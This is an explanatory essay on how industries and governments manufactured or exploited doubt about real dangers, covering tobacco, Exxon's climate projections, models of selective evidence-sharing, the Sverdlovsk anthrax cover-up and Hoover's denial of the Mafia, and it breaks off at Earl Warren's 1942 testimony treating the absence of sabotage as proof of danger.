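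In January 1954 the tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers (TobaccoTactics, *Hill & Knowlton*). They said they believed their products were not injurious, but relied mostly on the weaker claim that the authorities did not agree on the cause of lung cancer and that nobody had proved smoking was one of the causes. They also promised to pay for research, and set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to do it, with the geneticist C. C. Little in charge. The committee soon sent a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy-makers.

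The committee funded real science, but little of it could have settled whether smoking was harmful. In 1963 lawyers at Covington & Burling wrote that most of the research was broad and basic and "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory", as quoted in TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. Lawyers also helped to choose which projects the industry funded. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examines this practice using leaked papers. Some of the money went to excellent scientists, including Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His finding was useful to anyone who wanted to blame something other than cigarettes. In *Cigarette Disinformation*, Proctor (2014) credits this "distraction research" with ten Nobel prizes.

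In 1969 somebody at Brown & Williamson wrote in a proposal that "Doubt is our product", a sentence critics of industry have quoted ever since. Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science* gives the rest of the passage, in which the author calls doubt "the means of establishing a controversy" and the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind.

The 1969 proposal is very direct evidence of a strategy, but weaker evidence of what its author knew. The quotation marks around "body of fact" may mean that the author did not accept it as fact. In a related company paper reproduced in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the objectives include exposing "the greatest libel and slander ever perpetrated against any product", which reads like the work of someone with a grievance, though a person who feels wronged can still be spreading doubt for money. Teague's survey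 and Rodgman's verdict are better evidence that the companies knew of the danger.

### Why an open question was enough

A cigarette company in 1954 could not have proved that smoking was safe, because it was not, but the company only needed to keep people doubtful enough about the danger that they did not think precautions were worth the trouble. Quitting is hard, and an addicted smoker already wants a reason to carry on, so the claim that scientists are still arguing is enough. A legislator considering a law against a popular product can use the same claim as a reason to delay.

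As evidence of harm grows, it is also easier to defend calling the danger an open question than denying it. Any good study could refute the claim "smoking does not cause cancer", but "we need more research" is almost always true, and each new study raises further questions. The historian Allan Brandt, quoted in PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science*, says that by paying for research, tobacco companies implied that the existing studies were inadequate and looked like participants in science rather than its opponents.

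Cigarette makers did not invent all of these methods. The American sugar industry had set up a research foundation in 1943, and in 1954 the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* (2025) goes further, citing recently discovered company papers to claim that sugar companies invented many of the methods and passed them on directly. Hockett's move supports this claim, although the article's argument about fluoride is contested. According to Proctor, German tobacco manufacturers had their own scientific journal and "academy" while German health officials were campaigning against smoking, so the sugar industry may not have been first either.

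### Exxon's forecasts and its public statements

In 1977 James Black, a scientist at the oil company Exxon, told its management committee that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could make the Earth hotter than it had been for at least 150,000 years. Over the next quarter of a century, the company's scientists produced or passed on a series of forecasts of how fast this would happen. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), collected the ones they could find and compared them with what the temperature then did. (Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil.)

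"Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections" (2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers, which contained 16 temperature projections dated between 1977 and 2003. Twelve came from models that the company's scientists had built or run, usually with academic colleagues. On average, the projections showed warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade. Eighteen academic and government projections from roughly the same period averaged 0.19°C per decade.

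Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if it differed from the observed warming by no more than the statistical uncertainty. Of the 16 projections, 10 passed (63%). Some were high and low versions of the same forecast, and if each graph or table is counted once, 10 of 12 passed (83%). The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming that the temperature will not change. The company's projections averaged 67%. The forecasts that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988, which brought global warming to wide public attention, scored between 38% and 66%.

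In public, the company presented the science as less certain than its own research had found. A 1988 internal memo gave the aim as to "emphasize the uncertainty". Its scientists' projections were uncertain by about 21%, not much more than the 16% for independent projections, and no projection allowed for the possibility of no human-caused warming. Eleven of the scientists' documents from 1979 to 1985 estimated when the human effect would become detectable, and the middle estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, announced the detection in 1995. Yet in 2004 ExxonMobil was still telling the public that scientific uncertainties limited any objective judgement of the human role. In 2015 its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide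 would differ from those of 450, because the models were not that good. Exxon had projected in 1982 that the difference would be 1.3°C.

Exxon's scientists published some of the projections in journals, and anyone who read the academic literature could have learned as much from other researchers, so this was not a typical cover-up. The accuracy of the forecasts is also only partly relevant, because a company can sincerely distrust a forecast that later comes true. The stronger evidence against Exxon is its public statements, which claimed a degree of ignorance that its own experts did not report to management. Supran and Oreskes have given expert help in lawsuits against the company, and its defenders dispute the charge that it misled people, but the projections and the public statements are both on record and can be compared.

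The two industries were linked partly by shared personnel. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, follows a small group of prominent physicists through disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change. One of them, Frederick Seitz, ran a programme for R. J. Reynolds from 1979 to 1985 that gave scientists $45 million, partly to cultivate experts who could defend cigarettes in court, according to extracts that Eliason published under the title *Merchants of Doubt*. Seitz later helped lead an attack on a climate scientist. Oreskes and Conway think such men acted largely out of hostility to government regulation. If so, the companies funded people who already wanted to say what they said, and some of the most effective doubters were probably sincere about the politics, whatever they thought of the science.

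### The retreat through successive claims

As evidence accumulates, people who dispute a danger tend to give up one claim and move to another. On climate change, the sequence is roughly "it is not happening", "it is not us", "it is not serious", then "it cannot be fixed".

The statements that Supran and colleagues collected show the first two steps quite clearly. In 1997 Lee Raymond, later the first chief executive of ExxonMobil, questioned whether the Earth was really warming and said that some prophets of doom had predicted an ice age in the 1970s. Only about 14% of the relevant scientific papers from 1965 to 1977 had anticipated cooling. By 2000 he was writing that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming, and in 2005 he blamed natural variability, including sunspots. In 2013 Tillerson still described the main causes as uncertain. His remark about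 600 parts per million belongs to the third step, since he conceded an effect and questioned its size. A familiar example of the fourth step is the argument that one country's cuts are pointless while other countries' emissions grow.

The steps overlap. The Cato Institute, which ExxonMobil helped to fund, was still citing the ice age in 2004, four years after Raymond had switched to blaming natural causes. Different answers can serve different audiences, as they did for the officials Stanley Cohen met in Israel.

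All four claims support the conclusion that nobody needs to burn less oil. People who say "It is not us" may accept that the Earth is warming but blame the sun. If they were right, cutting emissions would not cool the Earth, so they have no more reason to act than people who deny the warming altogether.

An honest sceptic who began by doubting the temperature readings and followed the evidence would rightly pass through much the same stages, so retreat alone is not a sign of bad faith. Exxon's retreat looks different because its scientists had reached the final position before its executives publicly took the first, and because the executives gave the same practical advice however much of the science they conceded.

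After maintaining for decades that the danger of smoking was unproven, cigarette companies began to argue in court that everybody had always known about it, so a smoker who started in 1962 had only himself to blame. Proctor pointed this out at a symposium reported in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). The companies also promoted voluntary agreements on marketing. A 1989 planning document written for a large British-based tobacco company, discussed in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025), indicates that they knew these agreements did not work and promoted them to prevent laws that would work.

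### How genuine results can mislead

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a mathematical model in which a company can fool a careful reader without faking evidence, just by choosing which honest studies to pass on.

Suppose a test for harm comes out positive 55% of the time if a product is harmful and 45% of the time if it is safe. Twenty honest teams each run the test ten times on a harmful product. Together they would typically get about 110 positives in 200 tests. But each team has a 26% chance of getting fewer than five positives, which makes the product look safe, so about five of the twenty will get such a result. Those five might have 17 positives between them in 50 tests.

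A reader who starts with even odds of harm and follows the rules of probability multiplies the odds by 55/45 after each positive result and divides them by 55/45 after each negative one.

| What the reader sees | Positive tests | Reader's belief that the product is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty studies | 110 of 200 | 98% |
| Only the five that suggest safety | 17 of 50 | 4% |
| All twenty, and then the five again as if they were new | 127 of 250 | 69% |
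| Five studies from each side | 51 of 100 | 60% |

Every number the reader sees is genuine, and the reader does the arithmetic correctly. The last row represents a journalist who tries to be fair by giving each side equal space. Ten studies picked at random would typically leave the reader at 88%, so the journalist unintentionally makes the reader slower to be convinced.

In the full model, scientists share results until they agree, while policy-makers, who start out sceptical, hear from some of the scientists and also from a propagandist. Under many settings, the scientists become more than 99% sure of the truth and the policy-makers become nearly certain of the opposite. Policy-makers do better if they listen to more scientists. Adding scientists to the field does not generally help if policy-makers still listen to the same number, because the extra scientists produce more stray results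 for the propagandist to collect.

Larger studies are much less likely to mislead. If two teams had run 100 tests each, instead of twenty teams running ten, each would have had only a 13% chance of a misleading result, and three times out of four a propagandist would have had no such result to share. With 1,000 tests each, a team's chance falls below 0.1%. A propagandist who pays for research therefore does best to split the money into the smallest studies possible and publish only those with convenient results. Weatherall and colleagues find that this is often less effective than sharing other people's results, which is cheaper and harder to discredit.

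The model of propaganda through selective sharing of favourable evidence fits the early tobacco campaign less well than its developers suggest. They say this kind of propaganda works best when the true effect is small, but the effect of smoking is enormous. In seven large studies that followed people over time, smokers died of lung cancer at about 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. Of 25 studies that compared lung cancer patients with other people, all but two found a clear link. The American Tobacco Company had two studies of its own workers that found no extra deaths among smokers, but the Surgeon General's committee dismissed them in 1964 for "major defects". One defect was that they compared people fit enough to work with a general population that included the sick. With so little favourable evidence to select, the companies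 had to rely more on suggesting other possible causes and calling for further research. Selective sharing probably suits second-hand smoke better, because the added risk is much smaller. The companies repeated their strategy on second-hand smoke from the 1970s, according to the European Environment Agency.

The reader in the example is also too trusting. Someone who knew that the sender passed on every favourable study and no others would expect about ten out of twenty if the product were safe, so receiving only five would suggest that it was harmful. The method therefore depends on hiding the selection, which may be why the tobacco industry worked so hard to conceal its part in research.

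### When a campaign is worth its cost

In *Manufacturing Doubt*, Bramoullé and Orset (2015) ask how much a company should spend on disputing the harm done by its products. In their model, scientists gradually learn whether an industry's pollution is harmful, and the government regulates as strictly as the public thinks necessary. The industry can buy reports saying that the pollution is harmless. Citizens cannot tell these reports from real science, so they give each one the same weight as an honest experiment.

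In one worked example, an experiment gives the right answer 64.7% of the time, so each report the industry buys divides the public's odds of harm by about 1.8 (0.647/0.353). While scientists put the chance of harm below 30%, the industry buys nothing, because regulation will be light anyway. Above 30%, it buys just enough reports to hold the public's estimate at 30%. That takes about 1.4 reports when scientists put the chance at 50%, 5 at 90%, and 7 at nearly 97%. At 97% the industry stops buying reports altogether, and the public's estimate jumps from 30% to 97%.

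The industry stops suddenly because the campaign eventually costs more than it saves. As scientists approach certainty, the number of reports needed to cancel out what they know grows without limit, but the industry can never save more than the full cost of strict regulation. Before it stops, the industry spends the most when scientists are nearly sure, so a loud public controversy may mean that little disagreement remains among scientists.

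Bramoullé and Orset think this explains why industries sometimes reverse their positions abruptly. Real companies seem to hold out longer than the model predicts. By 1958 experts had nearly reached a consensus that smoking was harmful, yet cigarette companies kept denying it for another four decades. One likely reason is that a company that admits the harm invites lawsuits from everybody it has already hurt, which the model leaves out. Another is that addicted customers are easier to reassure than the model's citizens, which makes each report more effective.

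In the model, letting politicians decide how much research to fund is also risky. A government that wants its citizens to feel well off may prefer them to be falsely reassured, so it may fund too little research to settle the question, or just enough to leave the industry room to argue. An independent funding agency always reduces the resulting losses in the model, sometimes by paying for far more research than would otherwise make sense, to settle the question before anyone can exploit it.

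### How much delay the campaigns caused

Surveys show that many people remained unconvinced about the dangers of smoking. In 1954 the pollster George Gallup asked Americans whether smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and 41% said yes. In 1960 only a third of American doctors agreed that it was a major cause, and 43% of doctors smoked regularly. These figures don't show that the tobacco industry's campaign caused the doubt, since people were slow to accept the link for other reasons, and doctors who smoked had a personal motive to doubt it.

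There is one direct measurement of the tobacco industry's influence on belief. In 1972 the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, released the film *Smoking and Health: The Need to Know* and showed it to hundreds of thousands of people, including high school students. It then hired two research firms to question viewers before and after a screening. The share who agreed that smoking causes lung cancer fell from 74.9% to 57.1%. This is good evidence that a professional denial can lower belief, which experiments on warnings could not establish. However, it does not show that the change lasted or that anyone smoked more because of it, and the firms may have wanted to please their client.

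Cigarette consumption per person in the United States began to fall after the Surgeon General's report of 1964. Proctor calculates that if it had begun to fall in 1954, when the campaign started, "millions of lives would have been saved". That number is plausible, because he estimates that smoking causes about one death for every million cigarettes, with a delay of about 25 years. Two million deaths therefore correspond to two trillion cigarettes, which Americans smoked in a little over three years at their peak of about 630 billion a year. A decline that started ten years earlier could easily have prevented that much smoking over the following decades.

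The assumption that the decline would have started in 1954 without the campaign is weak. Proctor takes the recovery in consumption after a dip in 1953 as a sign that the campaign worked. But nicotine is addictive, and many frightened smokers would have gone back to smoking even without Hill & Knowlton's campaign. Smoking was also an ordinary part of social life, and the companies gave money to politicians, both of which could have slowed a decline. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that slow change may have been likely in any case, and that no model can show what happened in history.

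Later figures suggest that disbelief was only part of the problem. Three-quarters of the film's viewers already accepted the link before it started. They were not a representative sample, but by then Americans in general had heard the Surgeon General's verdict. Total consumption kept rising until 1982, partly because the population was growing. In China, smokers consumed about 500 billion cigarettes in 1980 and more than four times as many in 2010. Hundreds of millions of Chinese people remain poorly informed about the risk, but even if they were well informed, the government would have a reason to move slowly, because the state owns the tobacco monopoly and takes a large revenue from it.

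The effects of addiction and propaganda are hard to separate because each strengthened the other. A smoker who cannot easily stop will be glad to hear that the danger is unproven, while the same message would have less effect on someone with no craving. The campaign could have caused great harm even if it persuaded few people. If it delayed the fall in smoking by only one of Proctor's ten years, and deaths were proportional to the delay, it caused hundreds of thousands of deaths.

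The evidence on the oil companies' influence includes nothing as clear as the date when cigarette consumption began to fall. Fossil fuels are far more useful than cigarettes and harder to replace, and most of the benefit of burning less goes to people in other countries or not yet born, so governments had reasons to delay action even when they fully believed the scientists. Many voters also dislike remedies such as taxes and regulation, which may lead them to doubt the problem. The companies' campaigns probably made delay easier to defend, but nobody has convincingly measured how many years they added.

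## Governments and criminal groups that hid a danger

Governments and criminal groups can sometimes hide a danger so completely that the people at risk do not know it exists. Cigarette companies, by contrast, disputed the harm from smoking but could not hide the cigarettes or the patients. The Soviet government hid the danger from an accident at a military laboratory in 1979. The American Mafia also tried to stay hidden, but the most prominent person to deny its existence was the director of the FBI, who had his own reasons for doing so.

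### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, is an industrial city about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the south of the city. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours. A north wind carried the spores over an army base, a neighbourhood of one-storey houses and a ceramics factory. At least 66 people died.

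Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock. People usually catch it through the skin from infected animals, and occasionally by eating infected meat or breathing in spores. Doctors in Sverdlovsk admitted the first patients on 4 April without knowing what was wrong with them. One doctor found it strange that most of those dying were men and none were children, according to an extract from David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* on AbeBooks. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the leak.

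The KGB, the Soviet secret police, seized the hospital and public health records. Raisa Smirnova, a worker at the ceramics factory, spent a week unconscious in hospital. Before she could go home, KGB agents brought her a document to sign, which forbade her to talk about the events for 25 years, according to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald. Officials blamed the deaths on meat from sick animals. Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in the city, could tell from the pattern of cases that this was "utter nonsense", but he and his colleagues spent months seizing and testing meat anyway.

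The authorities could not hide dozens of funerals, so they falsely claimed that the victims had caught anthrax from animals. Much of the rest of what they said was true. The victims had died of anthrax, and the disease was well established among animals in the region, where a 1974 publication recorded 35 outbreaks between 1956 and 1968. Sheep and cattle south of the city had also just died of it, because the wind had carried spores to them as well as to the people. Inspectors may well have found infected meat, as they later reported.

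### The scientists who found the meat story plausible

American intelligence analysts first heard rumours of an accident from Soviet émigrés in 1979 but thought the evidence too thin. They then re-examined satellite pictures and intercepted signals from that spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, as Wampler and Blanton (2001) recount in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*. If the facility was making weapons, the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which it and the United States had signed and which allows only defensive research. The accusation became public in March 1980, and the Soviet news agency Tass replied with an article, "A Germ of Lying", which accused the Americans of trying to speed up the arms race.

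The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped to persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, to examine the evidence. The timing troubled Meselson most. According to textbooks, anthrax took five to seven days to make a person ill, but new cases had appeared over six weeks. As Meselson explains in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, a cloud of spores soon blows away, so its victims should all have fallen ill within about a week, whereas infected meat can sit in a refrigerator and make someone ill much later. The intelligence analysts dealt with the same problem by supposing that the early victims had breathed in spores and the later ones had eaten meat from infected cattle.

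There were other reasons to doubt the American version. Donald Ellis, an American physicist living in Sverdlovsk that spring, had noticed nothing unusual. Early reports of an explosion and a thousand deaths seem to have been wrong. The United States was also accusing Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, an accusation that proved unsubstantiated.

In 1986 Meselson went to Moscow to question Soviet doctors who had dealt with the outbreak, and in 1988 some of them presented their account to more than 200 American specialists. Meselson summarised it in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1988). According to the doctors, a plant near the city had failed to sterilise a 29-ton batch of bone meal properly. Farmers fed it to their animals, and some sold the meat privately when the animals fell ill. The doctors said the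 ceramics factory had so many victims because meat from an infected carcass was sold there. They said children escaped because families saved scarce meat for the adult who did the heaviest work, and because schools served only inspected meat. They also showed autopsy photographs of bleeding in the victims' intestines.

The account explained almost every oddity in the outbreak, and American scientists found it persuasive. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning biologist, had written after a visit to Moscow in 1986 that it was "very likely to be true". Meselson called it plausible and thought that further documents might remove "any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was a natural occurrence". He later told Statecraft that he had only been reporting what the Russians said and had no strong belief either way. That is more neutral than the 1988 article or his 1989 Senate testimony that the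 evidence supported the Soviet explanation. But he had been asking since 1983 to take investigators to the city, which was the right way to test the account.

### How investigators traced the leak

The Soviet Union collapsed before Meselson got permission. When his team arrived in June 1992, they found that two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue from 42 of the victims. The lymph nodes in the chest had bled in all 42, but those around the gut had bled in only nine, as Meselson reported in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (1993). This suggested that the victims had breathed in the spores. Most of them also had bleeding in the gut itself, because the infection had reached it through the blood, so the photographs shown in America were probably genuine.

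Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues mapped where the victims had been to find the source of the spores (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994). The KGB had taken the medical records, but the Russian government had used other KGB records to list 68 of the dead so that it could compensate their families. Jeanne Guillemin, an anthropologist, led interviews with relatives, friends and survivors about where each patient had spent the day. Of the 66 patients the team could map, 60 had worked, lived or attended classes in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

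Five army reservists among the patients helped establish the date of the release. They neither lived nor worked in the strip, but had attended daytime classes at the army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April, and the first people fell ill two days later. Weather records from the city's airport showed that between those two dates the wind blew along the line of victims only on the Monday. For the rest of April it blew in that direction less than 2% of the time. Meat could hardly explain this pattern, since shoppers would have carried it home in every direction.

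If everyone breathed in the spores on 2 April, some did not fall ill until about six weeks later. Experiments on monkeys had shown decades earlier that anthrax spores can survive in the lungs for that long, but the textbooks did not include this finding. The strongest argument for the meat story therefore rested on an honest mistake in which the KGB played no part.

The study did not establish what Compound 19 had been doing. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, an amount small enough to have come from defensive research. American weapons experts thought that pounds of spores had escaped. Ken Alibek, a defector who had been a senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, said that the compound produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

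President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, said in 1992 that military work had caused it. Some Russian generals continued to deny this. In 1998 one of them, Valentin Yevstigneyev, argued that nobody at the base had fallen ill, although the government's list of the dead included five residents of Compound 19.

### What the false story protected and what it cost

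The meat story hid a weapons programme that the Soviet Union had promised not to have. It may also have protected the people who caused the accident. Meselson suspects that the lie began inside Compound 19, because an officer who had just killed dozens of Soviet citizens would have been reluctant to tell Moscow. There is no direct evidence for this, but the Soviet military certainly kept secrets from the rest of the government. When the foreign ministry later had to declare the compound's location to the United Nations, the defence ministry would not provide it, so a Soviet diplomat got the coordinates from Meselson. Some of the officials who repeated the meat story abroad may not have known it was false.

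How much the cover-up harmed the people of Sverdlovsk is harder to judge, because the authorities did a great deal to protect them. They sent suspected cases to a single hospital, gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. Some of their precautions made little sense against bad meat. Residents near Compound 19 told CBS News that people in masks had washed the roofs and walls of their houses without explaining why. At least some officials seem to have been responding to the real danger while warning the public about meat.

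But because of the false story, some of the help probably went to the wrong people. Giving antibiotics to a patient's family made sense if the food at home was contaminated, but most victims had breathed in the spores during the day, many of them at work. A leaflet that one district printed on 18 April mentioned that anthrax can affect the lungs, but explained only how people catch the skin and intestinal forms.

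An honest warning in the first days might have saved lives. Meselson and colleagues list the first day of illness for 50 of the people who died, and 39 of them fell ill a week or more after the leak, so there was time to treat them before they had symptoms. Antibiotics should have worked, because Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, found no sign that anybody had altered the strain to resist them. About 7,000 people lived in the most exposed area, a manageable number to treat. Nobody knows how many of the 39 would have survived, because doctors who trusted the textbooks might well have stopped the antibiotics after a week or two, when spores were still alive in some people's lungs.

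Less evidence supports the claim, in The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*, that washing the streets and roofs stirred up spores and caused new infections. Meselson and colleagues concluded that few people, if any, probably breathed in spores that way, though their evidence is less informative about the handful of skin cases. Two people also lost their reputations, and perhaps their liberty, because of the official story blaming tainted meat. A Soviet legal journal reported in 1980 that a court had sentenced them for selling meat from sick animals. They may have sold it, but it did not cause the epidemic.

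Some of the damage to arms control is well documented. The Soviet Union moved its anthrax production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where Alibek developed a strain three times as lethal as the previous one. The plant could make an estimated 300 tons of spores in 220 days, and American inspectors did not see it until 1995. Alibek told PBS Frontline's *Plague War* that if the United States had pressed hard in 1979, the programme would have ended by the middle of the 1980s. That seems optimistic, because the programme continued even though the American government never accepted the meat story and publicly accused the Soviet Union for a decade.

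Inspection was the countermeasure that the Soviet Union most clearly avoided, mainly by keeping foreigners out of the city rather than by persuading them that there was nothing to see. Meselson wrongly found the Soviet account of the outbreak plausible, but he still argued in 1988 that both countries should open their laboratories to each other's scientists, a policy that would have exposed the account as false.

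### J. Edgar Hoover and the Mafia

In 1950 and 1951 a Senate committee led by Estes Kefauver travelled to 14 American cities to investigate organised crime. About 30 million people watched its televised hearings. Kefauver concluded that a national crime syndicate existed and that the Mafia was "no fairy tale". According to American Heritage's *How America Met the Mob*, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover insisted that it was a fantasy, and the attorney general, J. Howard McGrath, also saw no evidence of a central conspiracy. Smithsonian Magazine's *A 1957 Meeting Forced the FBI to Recognize the Mafia* reports that the FBI's New York office had 400 agents looking for communists and other "subversives" and four working on organised crime.

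The denial became much harder to maintain on 14 November 1957. The day before, Edgar Croswell, a New York State Police sergeant, had overheard the son of Joseph Barbara, a local drinks distributor, booking motel rooms for unnamed guests. Croswell suspected Barbara of bootlegging. The next day he drove to Barbara's house in the village of Apalachin and found dozens of expensive cars. He set up a roadblock, and guests began running into the woods. The police identified about 60 of them, including Vito Genovese and several other heads of New York crime families.

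Most of them said they had come to visit Barbara, who had a bad heart. This was a far weaker cover story than the Soviet one, because it required dozens of men from all over the country to have arrived on the same Thursday morning by coincidence. But the police had found no guns and had to let everybody go. Prosecutors eventually won convictions against 20 guests for obstructing justice, but higher courts overturned them all.

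Selwyn Raab, in a history of the New York Mafia quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, thinks Hoover ignored the Mafia for three decades because such cases were difficult and failure would have hurt the FBI's reputation. The historian Lee Bernstein instead emphasises the Cold War, when federal agencies were preoccupied with communism and gangsters seemed like a relic of Prohibition. The explanations could both be true, but they are historians' interpretations, and Hoover is not known to have admitted either motive. Some doubt about the Mafia was also reasonable, because talk of a secret Italian conspiracy had an ugly history. In 1891 a mob in New Orleans lynched 11 people after a court acquitted Italian-Americans of murdering the police chief.

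The FBI's *Using Intel to Stop the Mob, Part 2* (2007) dates the bureau's national "Top Hoodlum Program" to August 1953, four years before the Apalachin raid, whereas Smithsonian Magazine places it after the raid. The FBI says it already had information on 53 of the 60 men whose names Croswell took, and that the raid intensified its existing interest. It also points out that most racketeering, including gambling and loan sharking, was then outside its legal authority.

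The bureau is defending its own record here, but it gives an exact date, and the rest of its account is not hard to reconcile with Hoover's denials. It was collecting information on individual gangsters while its director denied that they belonged to a national organisation. Hoover never claimed that there were no gangsters, so his position was closer to what Stanley Cohen calls interpretive denial than to literal denial. It could still weaken the effort against them, because an agent who thinks 53 criminals are unconnected has little reason to look for the commission that settles their disputes. The FBI says that Apalachin helped it to realise that local and regional bosses were conspiring, and that it changed its strategy as a result.

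### What changed after the raid

Within four days of the raid, Hoover ordered a new effort against the mob, and he later authorised illegal wiretaps. Results came slowly, and Kennedy (1963) told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement by Attorney General Robert F. Kennedy* that until 1960 the federal government had only the "barest shreds of evidence" about what had happened at Apalachin. In the first six months of 1963, his department secured indictments of 171 racketeering figures, up from 24 in the same period of 1960. Its criminal lawyers spent 809 days in court in 1962, up from 283 in 1960.

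Disbelief cannot have been the only obstacle, because the sharp rise in indictments did not come soon after 1957. By 1960 hardly anyone could still doubt that the bosses knew one another, yet there were only 24 indictments in six months. Most of the growth came after Kennedy became attorney general and made organised crime a priority, and after new laws in 1961 and 1962 allowed the FBI to investigate interstate gambling and travel for racketeering. Kennedy also had an interest in presenting the years before he took office as a low point. The raid probably helped to bring about the new laws, because Congress had less reason to legislate against a syndicate while Hoover, the country's most famous policeman, called it imaginary. Hoover's denial would then have done more harm than can be judged from the number of agents in New York, but nobody can say how much sooner Congress would have acted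 without it.

Some of the inaction came from bribery rather than disbelief. Kennedy described officials in Beaumont and Port Arthur, Texas, including a sheriff, a district attorney and a police chief, who admitted taking large "political contributions", in one case $85,000 in five years. Bribed officials already know that the criminals exist, so better evidence of the danger would not have made them work harder.

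### Planted and convenient disbelief

In Sverdlovsk, the people who hid the danger also led others to disbelieve in it. They invented an explanation, confiscated the records that contradicted it and made a survivor promise to keep quiet. The Mafia kept its business secret and frightened witnesses, but Raab's and Bernstein's accounts of Hoover's denial do not depend on anyone having deceived him. He had his own reasons for not wanting a national crime syndicate to exist, and the syndicate benefited from his denial.

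The first kind of disbelief can be called *planted* and the second *convenient*. They can look alike from outside, since in both a danger goes unexamined and somebody benefits, but they tend to respond to different remedies. Planted disbelief depends on controlling evidence, so evidence the deceiver fails to control can expose it. In Sverdlovsk, that included the tissue kept by the pathologists, the memories of the victims' families and wind readings that the airport had routinely shared with foreign weather services. Convenient disbelief can survive a great deal of evidence. Hoover's lasted through the Kefauver hearings and years of reports in his own bureau's files, until a police raid made it embarrassing.

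Most real cases probably combine deliberate deception with honest error. The Soviet authorities planted the meat story, but it would have convinced fewer scientists without the textbook error and the false alarm over yellow rain, which they did not plant. People can also believe in a threat because it suits them. A leak at a weapons plant suited American officials who wanted to show that the Soviet Union broke its treaties, and they happened to be right.

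The Soviet government deliberately encouraged disbelief in the danger by spreading a false explanation to keep people from finding the real one. The Mafia gained from J. Edgar Hoover's denial that it existed, so an investigator who considered only who gained would have accused it of the same strategy, probably wrongly.

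## When a denial is taken as proof of the danger

People who learn that governments and companies have hidden real dangers may start to treat every denial as a sign of another hidden danger. Some go further and treat a lack of visible harm as a sign too. This reasoning, the proof claim, has often harmed people who were hiding nothing.

### Earl Warren and the missing sabotage

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, many Americans on the West Coast expected trouble from a *fifth column*, meaning people inside a country who secretly help its enemy. They suspected the nearly 100,000 people of Japanese descent in California, about two-thirds of them American-born. By late February there had been no sabotage, and some officials concluded that nobody had planned any. Earl Warren, the state's attorney general, disagreed. In *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State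 of California* (1942), he told a congressional committee that the lack of sabotage was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He thought the saboteurs were waiting for a set date. The chairman remarked that they would be "fools to tip their hands now", and Warren agreed, saying that a few scattered attacks would have put everyone on the alert.

Some of Warren's other evidence was weak for a similar reason. He had asked district attorneys to map the land that Japanese people owned or occupied, and found some of it near almost every landing beach, airfield, railway, power line, reservoir and oil field in the coastal counties from Point Reyes south. The list was so long that farmers of any origin would have lived near something on it. He also found it "almost unbelievable" that no Japanese person had ever reported disloyal activity to the sheriffs and district attorneys he consulted.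 But he had just told the committee that local officers had instructions to leave such matters to the FBI.

Warren testified after President Roosevelt had signed Executive Order 9066, which let the army exclude anyone from areas it chose, but the argument had reached Washington earlier. Walter Lippmann, one of the country's most respected journalists, used it on 12 February in his column *The Fifth Column On The Coast*, writing that the lack of important sabotage was a sign that "the blow is well-organized". According to Densho Encyclopedia's entry on the column, Lippmann had recently met Warren and General John DeWitt, the army commander on the West Coast. Two days after the column, DeWitt recommended removing everyone of Japanese descent, also citing the absence of sabotage as evidence that it was coming.

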